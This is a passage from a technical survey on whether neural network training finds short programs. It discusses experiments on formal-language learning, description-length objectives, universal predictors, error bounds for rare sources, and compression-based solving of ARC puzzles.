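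Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared SGD with the Bayesian posterior in a network that compresses several features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. At some critical points of the loss, the features are arranged as regular polygons. They found that the same polygons governed both the jumps of the posterior and the plateaus of SGD. Both processes tended to move from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity. They conjectured that jumps during training have Bayesian counterparts. However, the existence of a counterpart does not determine when training will make the jump, or whether descent from a given start will make it at all.

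Lavie and colleagues used a copying task for a more recent test on attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens it uses. The network receives 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five and must output the previous token at each position. The researchers reduced the posterior to two numbers, one for attending to all positions equally and one for attending to the previous position.

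For softmax attention, the usual type, the theory predicts an abrupt change at about 300 training sequences, where the most probable solution under the posterior switches from equal attention to a separate solution that copies. Networks trained with Adam changed just as abruptly at about the same point, and every run reached the predicted solution. For linear attention, a simplified type, the theory predicts that equal attention develops first and copying gradually replaces it. The Adam runs that did not get stuck followed this prediction closely.

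Lavie and colleagues note that earlier researchers saw similar stages during the training of two-layer transformers, which first ignored the context, then used how often each token appeared in it, and finally used the order of the tokens. This supports the claim that Bayesian inference and training pass through similar solutions, though only in networks far smaller than a language model. But when Lavie and colleagues plotted the training paths for linear attention on the surface defined by their two numbers, the paths did not follow the surface's slope. Gradient descent changes the weights, while the surface shows only how much posterior probability each attention pattern has.

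## Do trained networks find the short program when there is one?

If training searches for short programs, as Wan and Mei claim, a trained network should learn the exact rule behind its data once there are enough data to identify it. It should then give correct outputs for inputs longer or more unusual than any in its training data. Researchers have tested this on tasks where they know the rule and can build a perfect network by hand.

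Solomonoff induction meets a strict version of this standard. Suppose a deterministic N-bit program generates a sequence of bits. The prior gives every prefix of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−N). Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of at most 1/2, its probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most N times, so the predictor makes at most 100 such mistakes on the output of a 100-bit program, however long the sequence runs.

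### A network that has to count

A common test uses the formal language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. A network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. It can't predict when the a's will stop, but if it has counted them, it can predict everything from the first b onwards, including the end of the string. A program that counts without limit is short, and one that counts correctly only up to 72 is longer because it must also contain the number 72 and specify what to do after that.

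In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built a network by hand that gives the correct probabilities for this language for every n. It is an LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory cells have gates that control what each cell adds, keeps and outputs. One cell adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b, so it returns to zero exactly when the string should end.

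They then trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalties on large weights and the rules for stopping early. The best network was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72. From n = 73, it began to accept strings with one b too few. Its memory had a counter, but the count drifted slightly.

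Lan and colleagues chose this network by its loss on validation strings, which ran from n = 22 to n = 71, so its success ended almost exactly at the largest n used to select it. This suggests that the network had learned a good approximation to counting, and that they had selected a run whose approximation held over the validation range.

Doing better would barely reduce a network's training loss. In the grammar that generated the strings, each further a has a probability of 0.7, so a string has 73 or more a's with probability 0.7^73, or about one in 200 billion. Even with unlimited data, a network could be quite wrong about all of these strings with almost no increase in its average loss, so exact counting has to come from a preference for simple rules.

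Lan and colleagues also found that a wrong network can have a slightly lower training loss than a correct one. The lowest loss was 0.358 near the hand-built network and 0.357 near a network trained without early stopping, although test accuracy near the trained network reached only 65 per cent. A finite sample contains accidental frequencies, and a network that copies them fits the sample better than one that gives the true probabilities.

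The usual penalties on large weights count against the hand-built network. The L2 penalty (weight decay) is the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. The hand-built network's gates must be almost exactly 0 or 1, which takes large weights, so Lan and colleagues set many of them to 127. The sum of squares was at least 370,000 near this network, compared with about 420 near the best trained one. With either penalty added to the loss, the lowest point near the hand-built network was a different network that counted less well.

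### Charging for digits instead of size

Lan and colleagues replaced these penalties with a description length. Their objective is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data using the network. They write each weight as a fraction and encode the numerator and denominator separately. In this code, 127 takes about 19 bits and 0.337, which is 337/1000, takes about 41. The L2 penalty reverses the order, at 16,129 for 127 and 0.11 for 0.337.

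With this objective, the hand-built network was the lowest point in the neighbourhood. Its total was about 3,900, compared with 5,900 near the best trained network. The two fitted the data equally well, so almost all of the difference came from the trained network's long, unrounded weights.

The comparison has limits, some of which Lan and colleagues point out. They explored a grid of points along two random directions around each network, so better or worse solutions may lie elsewhere. They chose the weight 127 instead of 128 because it is shorter in their encoding, so the result depends partly on the language, as with any measure of program length.

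Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the test to six languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. For each language, they placed an exact network in the starting population of a genetic algorithm, which copies networks with small random changes to their weights and wiring and keeps the copies that score better. The table gives the selected network's loss on test strings, as a percentage above the best possible loss.

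| Language | Exact network | Network selected by description length | Excess loss with description length | Excess loss with L2 | Excess loss with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 bits | 139 bits | 0.1% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 bits | 241 bits | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 bits | 113 bits | 0.1% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 bits | 327 bits | 2.0% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
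| Nested additions | 967 bits | 431 bits | −0.4% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| A fragment of English | 870 bits | 414 bits | 2.0% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

Minimising description length gave the best results on all six languages, but it didn't always keep an exact solution. For parentheses and brackets, the search chose an approximate network of 327 bits. In a second experiment, which changed only the weights, Abudy and colleagues found an exact network of 490 bits. The approximate network fits the training data about 9 bits worse but takes 163 fewer bits to describe, so its total is lower. The exact network would have the lower total only with nearly 20 times as much data. Like Solomonoff induction, a learner that minimises description length therefore becomes exact only when there are enough data for the better fit to outweigh the exact rule's extra length.

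The genetic algorithm might have caused the failures of the ordinary penalties, so Abudy and colleagues also tried gradient descent. They could do this for three languages whose exact networks had smooth units. Every run started from the exact weights and moved away from them, and the test loss rose. The rise was at most 0.2 percentage points without a penalty, but reached about 4 points with L1 or L2. Writing down the weights for aⁿbⁿ took 274 bits before training and more than 5,000 afterwards.

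These results are weaker than they look. In most cases the penalties were strong enough to raise the training loss, so the networks fit the data too loosely, and a milder penalty might have done less harm. The growth in description length also exaggerates the change, because even a tiny adjustment turns a short fraction into a long one. The experiment shows that the exact networks were not minima of the usual objectives, but not that training replaced a simple rule with a complicated one.

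Nobody could run the matching test of minimising description length by gradient descent. The number of bits needed to write a weight as a fraction jumps as the weight changes, so it has no useful gradient. The successes so far come from evolutionary search. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) used it in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* to find networks small enough to analyse by hand, and proved that several of them are correct on every possible input. A search for short descriptions can therefore find exact rules for these languages, but it remained unclear whether gradient descent could do so with a suitable objective.

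### A description length that gradient descent can use

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed an objective of this kind for transformers. They start from a two-part code. To send the labels Y to someone who already has the inputs X, we first send a setting h of the network's weights and then the labels encoded with that network. The total length in bits is

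−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X; h),

where α is a prior over settings and p is the probability that the network gives to the labels.

What counts as simple depends on the prior. Shaw and colleagues call a code universal if, for every computable function f, some setting computes f and takes at most K(f) bits plus a constant to encode. For any data, the shortest total under such a code is at most a constant longer than the shortest total under any other two-part code. No transformer of fixed size can meet this condition, because its number of layers and input length are limited, so Shaw and colleagues consider a family of growing transformers. A family of codes is asymptotically optimal if its shortest total comes within a constant of the universal one as the networks grow.

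They prove that such codes exist by compiling a universal computer into a transformer. Most of the weights form an interpreter that is the same for every program. The program is stored in extra tokens placed before the input, each with its own adjustable vector. A prior that assigns a code length of |z| bits to the setting that holds a |z|-bit program z satisfies the definition. But this prior allows only settings that the compiler could produce, and these are isolated points, which gradient descent can't search.

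To make the objective smooth, Shaw and colleagues replace the single setting h with a probability distribution over settings, β. The network's description length becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior α to β. Suppose the prior for a group of weights consists of two narrow, equally likely humps, at 0 and at 1. Placing a weight firmly in one hump adds one bit to the description length, while leaving it as uncertain as it was under the prior adds nothing. A 1,000-bit program written into such weights therefore adds 1,000 bits, and the unused weights add none. The positions and widths of the humps are also adjustable. All the layers share the same weights, so a longer computation doesn't need a longer description. They prove that this smooth version is also asymptotically optimal.

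They tested it on the parity of all the bits in a sequence, with test sequences longer than those in training. The three networks differed in their objective or their starting weights:

| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of the network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Training loss only | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million bits | 100% | 60.4% |
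| Set by hand | Description length | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows point to a failed search rather than a wrong objective. The hand-set solution scores better on the objective than the one that training found, by a factor of more than 3,000 in length, and it is the one that generalises. Gradient descent from random weights never got near it. This goes against Abudy and colleagues' conclusion that the objective is at fault. They have good evidence for that with the usual losses, but gradient descent still failed with the corrected objective.

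Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller network that had to copy its input. During training, the prior collapsed into a single hump, whereas the hand-set solution had several narrow ones. This is probably because several narrow humps save bits only once the weights have gathered around a few values, and nothing pulls the weights toward those values while the prior has only one hump. If so, a better optimiser or a different smooth code might still succeed.

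The theorem holds only up to constants, which can be large for real data, and it applies to the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach. It also depends on where the program is stored. If the program is stored in the ordinary weight matrices instead of the extra tokens, Shaw and colleagues' construction needs a number of weights that grows as the square of the program's length. They suspect that common ways of compressing these matrices cannot remove the excess.

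As the example of pseudorandom generators showed, no efficient search can find every short program if standard beliefs in cryptography are right. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys research on how hard it is to find short descriptions. A central problem in this field is to decide whether any program within a given length can print a given string within a given time. Even this yes-or-no problem is probably hard in general, because several theorems show how to turn a procedure that can tell structured objects from random ones into a learning algorithm. But these results concern arbitrary programs of moderate size, so they don't explain why training fails to find a counter or a parity rule, either of which a programmer can write in one line.

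### Training on the outputs of random programs

A network can also find short programs without storing any particular one in its weights. It can learn to infer a rule from its input sequence, as the argument about mixture prediction suggests. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train such a network by making its training data resemble Solomonoff's prior.

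Grau-Moya and colleagues generate the data by feeding random programs to a universal computer, whose outputs then follow Solomonoff's distribution without anyone having to calculate it. They limit each program's length, running time and output length to keep the process finite. The network then learns to predict each output symbol by symbol. As the limits and the number of samples grow, the predictor with the lowest loss approaches a normalised form of Solomonoff induction. The researchers call it unrealistic to assume that a network can represent this predictor and that training can find it.

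Most random programs do nothing interesting. In one small programming language, choosing programs from a less uniform distribution produced 137 times as many interesting ones. This provably preserves universality if every program keeps some positive probability and a few mild conditions hold. It changes which programs count as simple, because the new distribution matches the prior of a different universal computer.

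The experiments compared networks with the ideal on data from variable-order Markov sources, for which the exact Bayesian answer can be computed. These sources generate each bit with a probability that depends on the last few bits, and how many of those bits matter depends on their values. For instance, after a 1 the source might produce another 1 with probability 0.9, whereas after a 0 the probability might also depend on the bit before it. A tree describes which bits matter in each case.

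An algorithm called context tree weighting averages over all such trees at once. For each context s, meaning a particular string of recent bits, it calculates

P_s = ½ · (probability of the data if the source looks no further back) + ½ · P_0s · P_1s,

where 0s and 1s are the two contexts that look one bit further. Each split multiplies the weight of a tree by another half, so the prior favours small trees. The algorithm gives the exact mixture without listing the trees, of which there are far too many to try one by one.

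Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several types of network, each in small, medium and large versions, on sequences from random trees up to 24 levels deep. They measured regret, which is a network's total log loss minus that of a predictor that knows the true source. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 bits, larger networks of every type had lower regret, and the large transformer and large LSTM matched context tree weighting. LSTMs still predicted well on sequences of 1,024 bits.

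The trained network adapts to a new source about as fast as exact inference allows, which is the best evidence in these tests that gradient descent can produce a Bayesian predictor. But these trees form a narrow class for which a fast exact method exists. Larger networks also did better on the outputs of random programs, and large transformers trained on these outputs did well on other tasks. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's mixture, so these results show that networks improve with size but not how far they still fall short of it.

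### What a small average shortfall allows

As Li and Teng showed, a network whose expected total log loss is within η bits of the ideal mixture's can still fail badly on a rare source. Averaged over sources by their prior weight, however, the squared errors satisfy an exact equation:

network's average error = ideal mixture's average error + network's error measured against the ideal mixture.

This holds because the average squared distance from a set of numbers to any guess equals their variance plus the squared distance from the guess to their mean. Here the numbers are the remaining sources' predictions, weighted by the sources' posterior probabilities, and their mean is the mixture's prediction at each step. The last term of the equation is at most 0.69η, so with η = 0.01, imperfect training adds at most 0.007 to the average error over the whole sequence.

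For a single source with prior weight w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w. If η = 0.01 and w = 2^(−20), roughly the weight of a source with a 20-bit program, then η/w is 0.01 × 2^20, or about 10,000.

We can build a predictor that is nearly this bad. Take a source that always produces the same sequence, and suppose the opening of that sequence also has a probability of about 2^(−20) under the mixture. Start with the ideal predictor and replace its next 10,000 or so predictions after that opening with 50/50 predictions. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only on sequences with that opening, which are about one in a million, so together they add at most 0.01 bits to the average loss. On the chosen source, however, the predictor makes all of these bad predictions. Each adds ½ to the squared error, for a total of more than 5,000, while the ideal predictor's total is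 at most 14.

Li and Teng also cover the cases in between. Suppose the test sources come from a family that makes up a fraction 1/C of the training data. Compared with the ideal predictor for that family, the network's average excess error is at most

0.69 · (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

With η = 0.01, the bound is about 28 for a family that makes up a thousandth of the data and about 3 for one that makes up a tenth. This supports the practice of adding examples of rare but important tasks, as long as the network reaches the same η on the new mixture.

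The theorems describe the worst errors that a small shortfall allows, and a real network's errors may be less severe. Li and Teng suggest that the contrast may explain why models with high benchmark averages can still do poorly on rare tasks. Their analysis assumes that test sequences are the same length as the training sequences. It leaves open what happens on longer sequences, such as those on which a network fails to count beyond 72.

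### Compressing a single puzzle

Gradient descent has also found some short descriptions with no training data beyond the problem itself. ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule, such as shifting every object one square to the right, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the missing second grid of another pair.

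Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, treat each puzzle as something to compress. They imagine a program that prints the whole puzzle, including some answer for the missing grid. If the shortest such program uses the rule to print the known grids, it will probably use the same rule for the missing one. Instead of searching through programs, their system, CompressARC, trains a network of 76,000 weights to turn random numbers z into the puzzle. Its loss is

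KL(distribution of z ‖ standard Gaussian) + cost of correcting the known grids.

The first term counts the bits needed to specify z, and the second counts the bits needed to correct the network's output. The missing grid contributes nothing to the loss, so the network can fill it in with anything. Liao and Gu read off the answer after 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes.

CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, with two guesses allowed for each. A standard image network trained only on each puzzle's example pairs solved 0.75 per cent. A conventional network with so little data would normally memorise the examples, but CompressARC's result shows that gradient descent on a kind of description length can recover a general rule.

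Much of the simplicity comes from the design, however. Liao and Gu built the network so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours changes the output in the same way. They also gave it operations such as shifting a grid by one square, and used the collection's training puzzles to guide these choices. The loss doesn't count the bits needed to store the network's weights, although the imagined program stores a new set of weights for every puzzle. Even at one bit each, these would take 76,000 bits, while seven known grids of 100 squares in ten colours take only about 2,300 bits to write out in full. The loss is therefore not the length of a complete program, and something other than the stated objective, probably mainly the hand-built structure, must stop the weights from storing the puzzle.

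Large pretrained systems now do far better on puzzles of this kind. In 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A system with that score can find the rule behind most new puzzles, so we should not infer its limits from those of LSTMs with three memory cells.

But such systems also search while they answer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. It suggests that a chain of reasoning can be read as a program written in ordinary language. A model that reasons at length can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. This is much closer to a search over programs than a single pass through the network is. Gradient descent gave these models the ability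 to search this way, but we can't tell from their scores how often gradient descent stores a short program in the weights.
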